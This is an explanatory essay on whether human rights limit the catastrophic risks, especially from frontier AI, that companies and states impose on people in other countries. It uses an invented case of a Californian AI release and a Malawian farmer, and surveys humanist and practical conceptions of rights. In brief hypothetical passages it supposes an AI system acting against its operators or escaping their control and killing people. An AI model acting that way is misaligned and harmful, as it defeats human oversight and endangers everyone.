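# Do human rights limit the catastrophic risks that may be imposed on people abroad?

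## What the dispute is about: rights, risks and people outside the decision

Human rights entitle every person to certain minimum treatment, wherever they live. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly treated them as limits on how a government may treat the people under its rule, forbidding torture or imprisonment without trial, for example. A few companies and states build technologies that could seriously harm people in countries that had no part in the decision. A newer dispute is about whether human rights limit the risks these companies and states may impose, and who would be bound by such a limit.

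Suppose a company in California releases a new AI system to the public. Its own engineers think there is a one in ten thousand chance (an invented figure) that the system will lead to mass death across the world, perhaps by helping someone design a pandemic virus or by acting against its operators in ways they cannot stop. The US government knows of the estimate and allows the release. A woman who grows maize in Malawi, a country with no frontier AI laboratory, now faces that risk along with everybody else. She has never used the system and has no vote in the United States. She may still benefit from the release, through cheaper medicines or better weather forecasts. Most likely nothing terrible will happen, and she will never learn that the risk existed.

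In this debate's terms, the company has imposed a risk on her, meaning it has acted in a way that might harm her, whether or not harm occurs. She is a non-participant, someone who neither takes part in developing the technology nor has a say over it.

### Who builds frontier AI

The case is artificial, but its division between builders and bystanders is close to the real one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, developers in the United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025, developers in China 30 and developers in South Korea five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies working alone made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven, together about half of the total.

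These counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so it does not cover every model. "Notable" is also a wider category than "frontier", which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so there are probably fewer frontier developers than these counts indicate. Outsiders can check little of what these developers make. The developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and a health ministry in Malawi that wanted to make its own estimate of the danger would have little information to use.

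No Taiwanese model appears in the figures above, but people in Taiwan still have a part in frontier AI, and their government has some leverage over it, because one company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. People can therefore participate to different degrees, but the farmer does not participate at all. Her position is unlikely to change soon. More governments, many of them in poorer countries, now have national AI strategies, but Stanford HAI still finds advanced model development and large-scale computing power in only a small number of countries.

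The harm may fall unevenly too. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and dependence on cheap labour make many poorer countries especially vulnerable. Most of their paper concerns lost export income, war, manipulation and authoritarian rule. They also discuss a chance of catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, because nobody has found a foolproof way to make the most advanced systems act on good values. They forecast unequal harm from existing weaknesses, and that reasoning fits the lesser dangers best. Extinction would kill Californians and Malawians alike, although they would still have had an unequal say beforehand and unequal shares of the profits.

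In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse doubts that governments could make up for that lack of a say. Risse argues that regulation serving human rights would need a regulator with practical reach over the main developers, a frontier industry within its own jurisdiction, and a firm commitment to rights. China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these. Other countries have to decide how to respond to rules they don't write, and every option has drawbacks.

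### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of death or ruin on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Such a risk can be small for each person but large in total. If the disaster in the example would kill everyone, the release adds one in ten thousand to the farmer's chance of dying. Across about eight billion people, the same chance comes to 800,000 expected deaths (8,000,000,000 × 0.0001). That figure is an average, and no actual outcome would match it, because the disaster would either not happen or kill everyone at once.

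The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses a different term, "systemic risk", and has special rules for models that carry it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other firms build on the model.

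Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so they do not have to prove those capabilities from scratch (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). The amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the definition of systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Systemic risk is in one respect the wider idea, since discrimination on a large enough scale could qualify without killing anyone. It is also narrower, because only impact on the Union market counts. Human extinction would meet that condition, but under the definition's wording, a disaster confined to southern Africa might not. The farmer therefore benefits from this part of the law mostly as a by-product of the protection it gives Europeans.

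### What a right is

To say that the farmer has a right against the company is to say more than that her safety matters. Most theorists analyse rights with a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld devised in the early twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* presents it, one person has a claim on another exactly when the other owes that person a duty. A claim-right therefore has a holder (here the farmer), a duty-bearer (the company, or perhaps the US government) and a content, which is what the duty-bearer must do or not do. The duty also has a direction, meaning that the duty-bearer owes it to the holder and not merely to the world at large.

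Hohfeld used the word "privilege" for the absence of a duty, so the company has a privilege to release its system if and only if it has no duty not to. If the farmer has a claim that the company not release the system, the company has that duty and therefore lacks the privilege. Hohfeld's scheme also includes powers, which are abilities to change claims and duties. A patient who consents to surgery uses a power to lift the surgeon's duty not to cut. The farmer could waive any claim she has in the same way, but nobody has asked her to.

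Risk makes it hard to say what the farmer's right covers. If she has only a right not to be killed by others, the company violates nothing unless the catastrophe happens, and by then there may be no survivors to complain. If her right also covers some risks of death, the release may violate it even if all goes well, but someone has to specify which risks count.

Rights are also hard to outweigh. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared them to trumps in a card game. On this view, the company cannot defeat the farmer's claim just by showing that the release would make a billion other people slightly richer. Hohfeld's definition specifies to whom a duty is owed, but not how strong the duty is, so this priority needs a separate argument. The philosopher James Griffin, however, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, describes human rights as "resistant to trade-offs,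 but not too resistant". Alan Gewirth thought that at least one right was absolute, the right of all persons not to become victims of a homicidal project, but that right would not settle the farmer's case because the company has no plan to kill anyone.

A right that gives way may still leave something owed to the person who holds it. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished violating a right, which is wrong, from infringing it, which may be permissible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a starving man eats a pie from somebody's windowsill. He may take the pie, but he still owes its owner an apology and, if he can manage it, compensation. So even someone who thinks the benefits of the AI system justify its release might think the company owes the farmer something for the danger.

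### Moral rights, legal rights and three kinds of duty

"Human right" can mean a moral right or a legal one. A moral human right rests on moral reasons and holds whether or not any government recognises it, while a legal one exists because states have made it law. On nearly any view that allows for moral rights, enslaved people in 1800 had a moral right to freedom, though the law of many countries denied it. The Thirteenth Amendment later put the right into US law, and Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major human rights treaty, put it into international law. Moral and legal human rights need not match, and Allen Buchanan has argued that philosophers should not try to fit both into a single theory. A good moral argument is therefore not enough to let the farmer bring a court case, but she may have a moral claim even if no treaty covers it.

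Philosophers disagree about how long either list should be. Henry Shue prefers a short one, on which human rights concern the "lower limits on tolerable human conduct" and leave most of politics to be settled by other means. The farmer's claim does not depend on a long list, because staying alive is about as minimal as the content of a right can be.

Each human right gives rise to duties to respect, protect and fulfil it. To respect a right is not to deprive people of what they have a right to, to protect it is to stop others from depriving them, and to fulfil it is to provide what they lack. Human rights treaties put these duties on states, and the duties mostly reach companies through national law, so when a private company releases a system, the US government's duty to protect matters most. If the US Army had built the system, the duty to respect would matter most. The duty to fulfil would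 cover the vaccines and food reserves that might help Malawians survive a disaster. Malawi's own government would usually be expected to provide these, but it is among the governments least able to pay for them. Many people who doubt that every state must provide for everyone on earth still accept that no state may kill foreigners, so an argument for the farmer that relies only on the duties to respect and protect has fewer opponents.

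### Two meanings of jurisdiction

Under human rights treaties, a state commonly owes duties only to people within its "jurisdiction", a word with two legal meanings. In general international law, jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce rules. In human rights law, it is the link between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights. Milanović (2008), in *From compromise to principle*, set out to separate the two ideas, and Watkins, writing on the European Convention on Human Rights, argues that they are very different concepts. For Besson, in *The Extraterritoriality of the ECHR*, jurisdiction in the human rights sense triggers a state's duties. For example, a state whose army illegally occupies a neighbour's land has no lawful authority to make rules there, but it must still answer for how it treats the inhabitants.

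The United States has the power to make rules for a company in California. Whether it has jurisdiction over a farmer in Malawi, for the purposes of human rights, depends on what a state must control. She is outside its jurisdiction if it must control her or the place where she lives, but within it if control over the source of the danger is enough. Courts disagree about this, most visibly in climate cases, where emissions from one country damage lives in another. The disagreement is partly philosophical. *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (2026) argues that if people have human rights simply because they are human, states must have climate duties to people beyond their territory.

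### Wrong, wronging and accountability

Much of the debate does not separate the questions of whether the release is wrong, whether it wrongs the farmer, and whether she can hold anyone to account for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

An act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Someone might condemn the release because its expected harms to the world exceed its expected benefits. The farmer's possible death counts among those harms, as anyone else's would, but the objection is not hers in particular, and she would have no grounds to object if the expected benefits were greater. A right gives her a complaint of her own, which can hold even if most people stand to gain.

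She may also have a complaint but no court or tribunal able to act on it. A Malawian court has no practical way to stop a company in California, and a human rights tribunal might find no jurisdictional link between her and the United States. She could still have been wronged. Even John Stuart Mill, who tied rights closely to enforcement, defined a right as something "which society ought to defend me in the possession of", and societies often fail to do what they ought to do. A firm can also be held accountable when it has done nothing wrong. Many legal systems, for example, make a firm that uses explosives pay for the damage even if it took all reasonable care.

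### Four answers

Humanists think that people have human rights simply because they are human, and that the farmer's rights bind whoever controls the danger, whether in her country or abroad. Defenders of the practical conception understand human rights through their role in international politics and law. They hold that these rights bind governments mainly towards the people they govern, so her claims are primarily against Malawi. Others hold that everyone has a claim to a minimum level of security and subsistence, and that the company may not push her below it to benefit people who are already above it. Those who judge by total expected benefit hold that the release is permissible if it does more good than any alternative, counting her interests equally with everyone else's.

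These camps disagree about how large a chance of death must be before imposing it violates a right, since everyone who drives a car puts strangers at some risk. They also disagree about whether the farmer herself must consent or her government could consent for her. Lawyers disagree about when a state has legal obligations to people outside its borders, and about whether treaties that states signed decades before frontier AI existed already require them to restrain it.

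## The view that everyone's rights bind whoever controls the danger

Humanists hold that the Malawian farmer has rights because she is human, but they disagree about which feature of human beings gives rise to such rights. In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, the philosopher John Tasioulas lists the main candidates as human dignity, basic needs, universal interests, the value of personhood, or some mixture of these. Some philosophers still think human rights require a religious foundation.

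James Griffin grounded human rights in personhood. He complained that people used the term "human right" with almost no criteria, and he proposed to define it through "normative agency", the capacity to form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. The farmer uses this capacity when she decides whether to keep the farm, join a church or send her daughter to school in the city. Griffin thought that rights protecting such a life must also protect being alive, so the right to life demands some help from others as well as restraint. He limited this help to what a person needs to live as an agent, which is much less than a flourishing life requires.

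A newborn baby in the farmer's village has no idea of a worthwhile life yet. Griffin replied that children gain human rights as they gain agency, and that humans without agency have other moral protections that are just as good. Critics doubt that these protections are good enough for everyone he leaves out. Angela Müller, in *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers*, avoids some of this problem by starting from dignity, which she derives from the nature all humans share as beings potentially capable of reasoning, reflecting on themselves and choosing how to live. The baby has that potential, although people with the most severe brain damage remain a hard case. The farmer qualifies for human rights on all of these accounts.

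### General and special rights

The grounds of her rights also affect whom they bind. In a 1955 essay (later published in French as Hart 2011), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished special rights from other rights. A special right arises from a dealing or relationship between particular people, and only those people have the matching duties. In an example from Pomona College's *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024), A promises B a pencil, and B then has a right to it that binds only A. Hart also traced special rights to consent, the tie between parent and child, and joint undertakings. In a joint undertaking, people who restrict their own freedom under shared rules may expect the same of others who benefit.

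General rights need no such history. Everyone capable of choice has them, and they bind everybody else. A person has a right not to be murdered by a stranger even if the stranger never promised anything. Hart thought that all general rights were instances of a single equal right to be free, and he denied that babies have rights. Humanists can use his distinction without accepting either view.

If human rights are general rights, they bind the company in California and the US government even though neither has had dealings with the farmer. Americans may owe one another many things they do not owe her, such as pensions, because they have lived under the same laws and paid the same taxes. But her right not to be killed by them does not depend on such ties.

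### The factory argument

Gabriel Sanchez Ainsa, in *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations*, uses the same idea to argue about what states owe to foreigners. Suppose a state has effective control over factories whose smoke, according to an environmental impact assessment, can cause severe and lasting illness. Hardly anyone doubts that the state must regulate them for the sake of the people living nearby. Now suppose that the same smoke drifts over the border into a neighbouring state. The argument then runs as follows:

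1. A state must take adequate steps to keep an activity it controls from foreseeably damaging its own residents' human rights.
2. It owes residents these steps because they have dignity as human beings.
3. People across the border have equal dignity.
4. No difference between the two groups justifies protecting one from the smoke and not the other.
5. The state therefore owes people across the border the same steps.

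Sanchez Ainsa's argument shows what humanism commits people to and leaves its truth open.

Opponents would reject different steps of the argument. Someone who judges by total expected benefit rejects the first step as a claim about rights. They would usually want the factories regulated, because the smoke makes so many people ill, but would drop the demand if the factories' products were valuable enough. Defenders of the practical conception, among them Charles Beitz and Samantha Besson, reject the second step and tie the duty to residence or to a state's authority over a person. Someone who holds this view could say that dignity gives people a claim to a government's protection only if that government also taxes them, polices them and can imprison them. Hardly anybody openly denies that foreigners have equal dignity. People who think that states may favour their own members attack the fourth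 step.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. One consideration in favour of that step is that it is hard to believe a limit on what a government may do to human beings depends on which way the wind blows. If the wind carries the chimney's smoke inland and residents fall ill, the government has a human rights duty to act. On the rival view, that duty lapses if the smoke blows over the border and makes foreigners ill instead, though the neighbouring state may still have a complaint under other rules.

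Müller makes a related point by focusing on the duty instead of the person who benefits from it. Human rights restrict what a state may do, so a state that accepts them accepts limits on its own officials and policies, and these limits still apply when the effects occur abroad. She also thinks that a state has no moral value apart from its service to human beings, and that its concern for them cannot depend on where they live.

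She goes further and suggests, less convincingly, that anyone who confines the duties to a state's own territory has given up the core idea of human rights. For instance, everyone could have a right to education even if only one government had the duty to provide any given child with a school. Critics and humanists disagree about which rights work like that, and an argument about the meaning of "human rights" cannot settle the disagreement.

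### From steady smoke to a small chance

Müller (2024), in *Beyond Territoriality*, counts AI systems among the technologies that let states infringe human rights abroad without being physically present there. In the invented case, the US government controls the source of a foreseeable danger, much as the factory state does. Its duty to protect the farmer is wider than the company's duty to respect her life, which Müller explains by their different powers. States can make laws, punish and tax, so they must protect people and provide for them as well as avoid harming them. Companies lack that authority, so their duty is probably mainly to avoid harm.

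Smoke can harm foreigners and spare residents, and a taller chimney might even help residents by sending the smoke further away. With an AI system that could kill everyone, the same safeguards protect Californians and Malawians. A duty to Malawians can still add to what the government owes at home, because the steps that count as adequate presumably depend on how many people are in danger. If the system has a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths are 34,000 among about 340 million Americans and 800,000 worldwide. A government that counted only its own residents might reject a year of extra testing as too expensive, even though it would have to require the testing if it counted everybody.

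The farmer has no vote and no usable court, and would find it harder than a Californian to get the American public's attention. Müller thinks the duty to protect outsiders comes from their being human, but that these disadvantages make the protection more urgent.

The small probability causes more difficulty for the argument. Unregulated factories will probably make people across the border ill, whereas the release, if nobody stops it, has only a one in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. Sanchez Ainsa's principle covers reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include both, but the argument's first step, that a government owes its own residents protection against the risk, is no longer obvious. Governments let airliners fly over cities and let laboratories store dangerous viruses. If the US government does not owe its own residents protection against a chance as small as one in 10,000,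 comparing the farmer with them does not show that it owes the farmer protection.

The factory argument rules out a lower standard for foreigners. Under it, the US government could not require safeguards in the version sold to Americans while allowing the company to release an unguarded version everywhere else. But the argument requires only equal treatment, so a government that is equally careless with everyone can satisfy it. A humanist who wants to say that both versions are too dangerous needs a separate account of how large a risk must be before imposing it violates anyone's rights.

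Dignity and agency also explain why a steady harm violates rights more easily than they explain why a remote risk does. Smoke that scars a man's lungs narrows what he can do with his life, while a risk of catastrophe that never comes about leaves the farmer's plans as they were. Sanchez Ainsa's account can avoid this problem because it includes, in the duty to respect rights, taking positive steps to prevent one's own actions from causing harm. A state that skips those steps has failed in its duty even if no one is harmed. Many people would say the same of a hospital that never tests its oxygen alarms, even on days when nothing goes wrong.

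Müller adapts a proposal by the international lawyer Yuval Shany into a legal test. A state has duties to a person abroad if its conduct could have a direct, significant and foreseeable effect on her rights. It may also have duties to her because it holds a special legal position or a position of power towards her, as an occupying army does. An effect is foreseeable if the state could and should have seen the danger coming, even without certainty, so the state has to keep assessing what its policies might do to people elsewhere. The engineers' estimate would satisfy this condition. Significance depends partly on which right is at stake and how many people the conduct could affect, so a threat to billions of lives plausibly counts as significant, though Müller sets no minimum probability.

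The link between the release and the deaths may not be direct enough. Müller thinks a causal chain with two links is usually short enough, as when a state fails to forbid a private firm's abuses abroad, but that a chain with more than three needs a particularly strong connection, such as an intention to do harm. If the system itself escapes its operators' control and kills people, the chain is fairly short. The chain is longer if a terrorist uses the system to design a virus, an accomplice makes the virus and someone else spreads it. Neither the company nor the government would have intended that outcome.

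Müller also asks whether the state's conduct was necessary for the harm. She argues that Denmark lacked a sufficient link to people in Morocco who complained about religious caricatures in Danish newspapers, partly because newspapers in many other countries might have published the same thing. The US government could similarly argue that if it had stopped this company, a rival in another country might have released a comparable frontier AI system a few months later. Sometimes that will be true, although the delay could still matter if researchers used it to find a defence. But if three governments each had a developer capable of building the system, each could use the other two as the same excuse, and none would be answerable to the farmer even though together they controlled the whole danger.

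### Whether universal rights create unlimited duties

A common complaint about humanism is that it makes duties as universal as rights. If each person's human right to food binds everyone else, every state would seem to have a duty to feed the whole world.

Sanchez Ainsa replies that the factory argument does not require that much. It requires only that each state respect the rights of people everywhere, protect them from companies and others under its effective control, and provide a remedy when it fails. Whether a state must also fulfil the rights of people abroad remains an open question, but the other duties do not depend on the answer.

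Müller accepts more than this minimum. She thinks every state should help to promote human rights everywhere, mainly by working for fair international institutions, and that more specific duties depend on a state's link to the people concerned. Her example is a boat of migrants in distress in the Mediterranean. Italy has ships close by and knows about the emergency, so it must rescue them. Germany shares an asylum system and a border agency with Italy, so it should press for a rescue and support it. Nicaragua has no duty to fly the migrants to safety, though it might manage to, since it is only one of 195 states that could try. In the AI case, the United States would be in Italy's position. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, might be in Germany's. Brazil would have to do little more than argue for better international rules.

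This reply works better against demands for aid than against risk. Once the duty to respect rights includes preventing foreseeable harm, it covers much of what a rich country does. Exporting cars puts foreigners at some risk, and so does feeding antibiotics to pigs, because resistant bacteria cross borders. A state that had to remove every such danger would have to stop most of its trade.

Müller limits the duty to lawful and proportionate means, and she often requires certain conduct rather than a guaranteed result. A government that had made the company test its system thoroughly and fix the faults might therefore have done its duty even if disaster followed. But a government cannot decide whether a precaution is proportionate without some view about which dangers justify which burdens, and that view does not follow from the universality of human rights.

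### Whether a state may favour its own people

Most people think a government may care more about its own citizens than about foreigners. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose position Müller reconstructs, argues that people who value a relationship see it as a reason to put the other person's needs first, and that no believable morality for human beings could leave such reasons out. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) similarly argues that compatriots have special duties to one another, because national identity is valuable in itself and helps people pursue democracy and social justice together.

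A father who can afford medicine for only one child may buy it for his daughter and leave the neighbour's son without, but he may not test it on the boy first to make sure it is safe for her. His love for his daughter permits him to help the boy less, not to endanger him. By the same reasoning, the US government may send vaccines to Americans first during a pandemic, but it may not allow a release that puts the farmer's life at risk just because it will give Americans cheaper medicines.

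Miller's position allows for this limit. He holds that partiality must be weighed against protecting human rights, which includes a duty to refrain from harm. According to Müller, Miller in his later work grants foreigners claims to only the most basic rights, and mostly to restraint rather than help. These claims are enough to cover the farmer's case.

An opponent could defeat her claim only by saying that a state has human rights duties to its own members and nobody else. Müller argues that few people could accept this, because it would mean that soldiers abroad have no human rights duty to refrain from torturing the local population. The argument would also have to cover every state, including North Korea, and it is hard to see why North Korea's political community is so valuable that its government may disregard everyone outside it.

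Someone could instead object that only the company endangers the farmer, and that the US government merely fails to help her, which partiality allows. This would be persuasive if the government could do little about the release. But it has the legal power to stop the company, knows what the engineers think and has let the company go ahead. Similarly, if a state licensed a leaking reactor on its border, few people would say it had merely failed to help its neighbours.

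Partiality is harder to dismiss when the release would save American lives and not just make Americans richer. The government might believe that a hostile state is about to deploy a more dangerous system, and that releasing the American one now would help defend against it. Residents' human rights would then count in favour of the release. Müller accepts that insiders' security can outweigh outsiders' claims in a particular case, and objects only to excluding those claims from the start. A humanist could therefore accept the release if it also made the farmer safer, or perhaps if the government had no safer defence. The government would still have to count the farmer's life equally with a Californian's, and it would need evidence that the hostile system exists.

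## The view that human rights bind governments mainly towards the people they govern

Humanists start with the farmer and then look for whoever owes her protection. Defenders of the practical conception instead start with the treaties, UN committees, diplomatic protests and campaigns in which people already invoke human rights, and try to work out what the rights are for. *Global Governance and Human Rights* (Lafont 2012) describes this method as identifying the aim of the practice, then the function of human rights in pursuing it, and only then deciding what a human right is.

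One reason for this order is that a philosopher could give a correct account of some important moral right and still miss the idea of a human right that diplomats and campaigners use. Perhaps everyone has a moral right, simply as a human being, not to be betrayed by their friends, but no treaty contains such a right and no government would sanction another over it. The other, practical reason is that a right does little for anyone until somebody in particular has to act on it, and Beitz complains that humanists treat the question of who must act as an afterthought.

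### Rights as limits on sovereignty

*The Law of Peoples* (1999), by the American political philosopher John Rawls, is usually considered the first account of this type. Rawls writes, in a passage quoted by Lafont, that human rights "specify limits to a regime's internal autonomy". Other countries may not justifiably use sanctions or force against a government that honours them. Because violations can expose a government to these measures, Rawls kept the list short. It includes life (with the means of subsistence and security), freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and the equal application of rules. It omits voting, education and full protection against discrimination. Some critics think even this list is too long, because little short of genocide or mass killing could justify an invasion.

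Rawls includes the farmer's right to life on his list of human rights, but he uses it to determine when foreigners may act against a government because of how it treats its own population. Malawi's government has done nothing to deserve sanctions. Other principles in Rawls's theory, such as those on war and non-intervention, mostly govern what the US government may do to Malawians.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also defined human rights as limits on sovereignty, but allowed for milder responses than force. For Raz, the actual or anticipated violation of a human right gives others a reason to act against the violator internationally, though other reasons may defeat it. In the AI case, others could therefore object before a catastrophe happened. Raz also accepted that people hold human rights against individuals and organisations, which leaves room for a claim against the company. Lafont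 replies that Raz is then no longer defining human rights, because if they bind many agents besides states, limiting sovereignty is only one of the things they do.

### Beitz's two-level model

Charles Beitz, a political theorist at Princeton, developed the fullest version of the practical conception in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). He thinks the practice of human rights arose after the Second World War to protect individuals from what their own governments do or fail to do.

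At the first level of Beitz's model, each state must respect, protect and fulfil the rights of the people who live in it. These rights protect urgent interests, such as staying alive, against "standard threats", which are dangers, such as torture and arbitrary arrest, that people can expect under the typical conditions of life in a world of states. At the second level, if a state fails to do this, through lack of will or means, its failure becomes a matter of international concern. Other states, international bodies and campaign groups then have a reason to criticise the government, put pressure on it, help it or, in bad cases, interfere, though they may have better reasons to stay out. Beitz holds that outsiders may step in but do not generally have to.

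Ling, in *Book Review*, summarises Beitz's three conditions for a human right:

1. The interest must be important both to a reasonable person who would benefit from the protection and to a reasonable person who might have to provide it.
2. The threat must be predictable, and a state must be able to deal with it through law or policy.
3. If the person's own state fails, some foreign states must have both the ability and a reason to act.

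The farmer's interest in staying alive easily meets the first condition. An AI catastrophe is less clearly a standard threat. None has ever happened, and the engineers in the example think one is very unlikely. Someone might say that a catastrophe with a one in ten thousand chance of happening is no more a standard threat than an asteroid strike.

However, governments routinely guard against some disasters that have never happened in their country. A country that has never had a reactor meltdown still inspects its reactors, because it runs them every day. Companies also release new frontier systems repeatedly. At the invented odds of 1 in 10,000 per release, 200 independent releases would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.02). Whether the threat seems ordinary also depends heavily on how it is described. A machine that wipes out humanity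 sounds exotic, but the same threat can be described as a company endangering strangers for profit while a regulator does nothing, which has often happened.

Two other writers support counting AI as a standard threat. Lafont argues that the content of human rights has to change as the dangers people face and the institutions able to deal with them change. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights mostly protect people from having risks imposed on them, not from harm as such. On that view, the release could be a human rights matter even if no harm follows.

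### Which government has failed?

Suppose catastrophic AI is a standard threat. Under Beitz's model, the Malawian farmer's claim to protection is first against her own government. That government cannot inspect the AI system or forbid its release, though it can store grain, buy vaccines and protest to Washington. If it does all this, it has not neglected her. But Beitz also counts lack of capacity as a failure, so outsiders have a reason to help.

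The United States is one of those outsiders, so in this model the government that let the company go ahead is a possible helper of Malawi, like Norway and Japan. Beitz could say that it has a stronger reason to help than they do. He suggests, when discussing poverty, that a rich country may have reasons of fairness to help a poorer one if their dealings have benefited the rich country more, and Americans would probably receive most of the profits from the release. But this is still a reason to assist, which other considerations can outweigh. It doesn't address the farmer's complaint that the United States is allowing a company to endanger her.

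Beitz's model protects the farmer better indirectly, through the US government's first-level duties to its own residents, whom the system also endangers. If releasing the system violates Californians' rights, the United States has failed in those duties, and foreign governments have a reason to object. Any safeguards that follow would also protect her.

This protection lasts only as long as Americans share the danger. If the company sold a version with careful safeguards at home and one without them in southern Africa, and any damage would stay there, no American's right would be at stake. The same might be true if Americans could validly accept the risk for themselves.

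The measures Beitz would allow foreign governments to take range from assistance to intervention. No country is going to invade the United States over a software release, and few could impose sanctions that hurt it. If a human right existed only where some foreign state could enforce it, people would have the fewest rights against the most powerful governments, which seems backwards. Beitz can avoid this result because he counts public criticism as a form of international action, but since even Malawi can criticise the United States, the third condition then rules out very little.

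Governments might also object from bad motives. China would gain commercially if an American laboratory had to delay its product, and might claim concern for Malawian farmers for that reason. Beitz suggests a central international regime to regulate interventions, but Ling points to scholars who doubt that states would create one, and thinks Beitz should have considered how much self-interest is acceptable. An objection can be sound even if the government making it has bad motives. China's commercial interest would be a reason to check the engineers' estimate independently, not to ignore it.

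### Besson's view that rights depend on authority

Because Beitz ties a state's first-level duties to residence, his model has trouble with soldiers who torture prisoners abroad. Samantha Besson avoids this problem by tying the duties to authority. She thinks human rights protect people's equal standing in a political community, so a state owes these duties to anyone over whom it has effective control, at home or abroad. This covers a prisoner in a foreign military jail and the population of an occupied town. In *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, Besson explains that the control usually has to be regular, not a single episode, and sometimes has to resemble a government's.

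The US government does not tax or police the farmer and has never given her an order. On Besson's view, it therefore owes her no human rights duties in this case, even though it can foresee the danger and could stop it.

Since 2017 several human rights bodies have taken the opposite view and treated control over the source of a harm as enough to give a state duties towards the people affected. Besson thinks they have confused whether a state owes someone a duty with how much care that duty requires. Foresight and the ability to intervene help to determine how much care is required. If a prison governor knows that one inmate plans to attack another and can separate them, the duty of care requires the governor to separate them. But the duty itself exists because the state holds both men in its prison. *The 'capacity-impact' model of jurisdiction* makes a similar criticism of UN bodies and argues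 that their approach leaves jurisdiction with no real meaning.

Besson (2023) objects in *Due Diligence in International Law* that the old principle "ought implies can" has become "can implies ought". This is a good objection to unlimited duties of rescue, but a weaker one to duties not to harm. A man with a loaded gun has a duty not to fire it at a passer-by because the shot could kill her, even if he has no earlier relationship with her. Sanchez Ainsa applies the same reasoning to states in *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations*, holding that a state that can kill someone ought not to do so.

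Besson could agree about the gunman, because her claim concerns international human rights law and not morality in general. But then her argument doesn't count against the farmer's moral claim, and the disagreement is about which body of law should protect the farmer. Her view still has uncomfortable results. If a state fires a missile at a woman in a foreign city that it neither occupies nor governs, it seems to follow that the state may have broken the laws of war without violating the woman's human rights.

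Besson (2012), in *LJIL Symposium*, also objected to a proposal that any "strong nexus" between a state and a person should be enough to create a duty, on the grounds that if nobody can define the link in advance, the duty cannot arise in advance either. A government deciding whether to allow a release needs to know to whom it owes duties when it decides. This is a serious problem for a vague test, especially if the danger is a terrorist attack that could happen in any city. It matters less for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the government already knows who is at risk.

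### How Besson would protect outsiders

Besson thinks that legal duties other than human rights already forbid states to endanger foreigners, or should. Under general international law and environmental law, a state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm across borders. This may mean passing laws, setting up a regulator, and notifying and consulting the countries at risk. In the AI case, the US government might have to require tests and share the engineers' estimate with Malawi before the release.

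In some respects, these duties suit an unlikely catastrophe better than human rights do. Besson notes that human rights law usually requires a "real and immediate" risk, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster may not qualify. Environmental law's precautionary principle calls for early action against serious or irreversible harm that science cannot yet confirm, although lawyers dispute how binding the principle is. Environmental law can also cover future generations, which Besson thinks human rights duties cannot do because a right does not outlive its holder's capacity to claim it. Someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all later generations might therefore prefer Besson's alternative.

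She also distinguishes human rights duties from "responsibilities" for human rights, which all states share. These include regulating multinational companies under a state's control so that they do not harm people in other countries. The United States would have to restrain the company, partly to help Malawi meet its own duty to the farmer. In practice, this could require the same tests and delays as a human rights duty, but the United States would not owe them to the farmer, who could not claim them.

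Besson allows her a few indirect protections. If she managed to sue the company in California, the court would have a kind of legal control over her. That control would oblige the United States to give her a fair hearing without discrimination, but not to provide a safe AI system. Besson also thinks states owe their human rights duties to other states and peoples as well as to the individuals who hold the rights. Malawi could therefore demand that the United States protect Americans from the release, which gives legal backing to the indirect route in Beitz's model.

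Another possibility is to bind the company itself. In Besson's view, companies currently have no duties under international human rights law, and the draft treaty under negotiation when she wrote required only that states regulate them. Besson regrets this and thinks the best remedy would be to give companies direct duties under international law. The farmer would then have protection against the firm that builds the system, even if the US government failed to regulate that firm properly.

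### Lafont's objections

Sanchez Ainsa argues that Beitz and Besson both assume human rights are what Hart called special rights, which depend on a relationship. For human rights, that relationship would be living in a state or being subject to its authority.

Sanchez Ainsa credits Lafont with an objection to this assumption. If human rights arise from membership in a state, they should bind only that state. But Beitz himself says human rights are distinctive because their violation concerns the whole world. If Malawi's government starts imprisoning its critics, Norway has a reason to protest, even though the prisoners have no relationship with Norway. The prisoners' membership in the Malawian state cannot explain why Norway has that reason.

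Defenders of the practical conception could reply that everyone also belongs to a wider association. Citizens of EU countries have rights through the Union, which is not a state. Similarly, the UN Charter and the main human rights documents may have created a global legal order in which each state has the first duty to its own people and other states have back-up duties to them.

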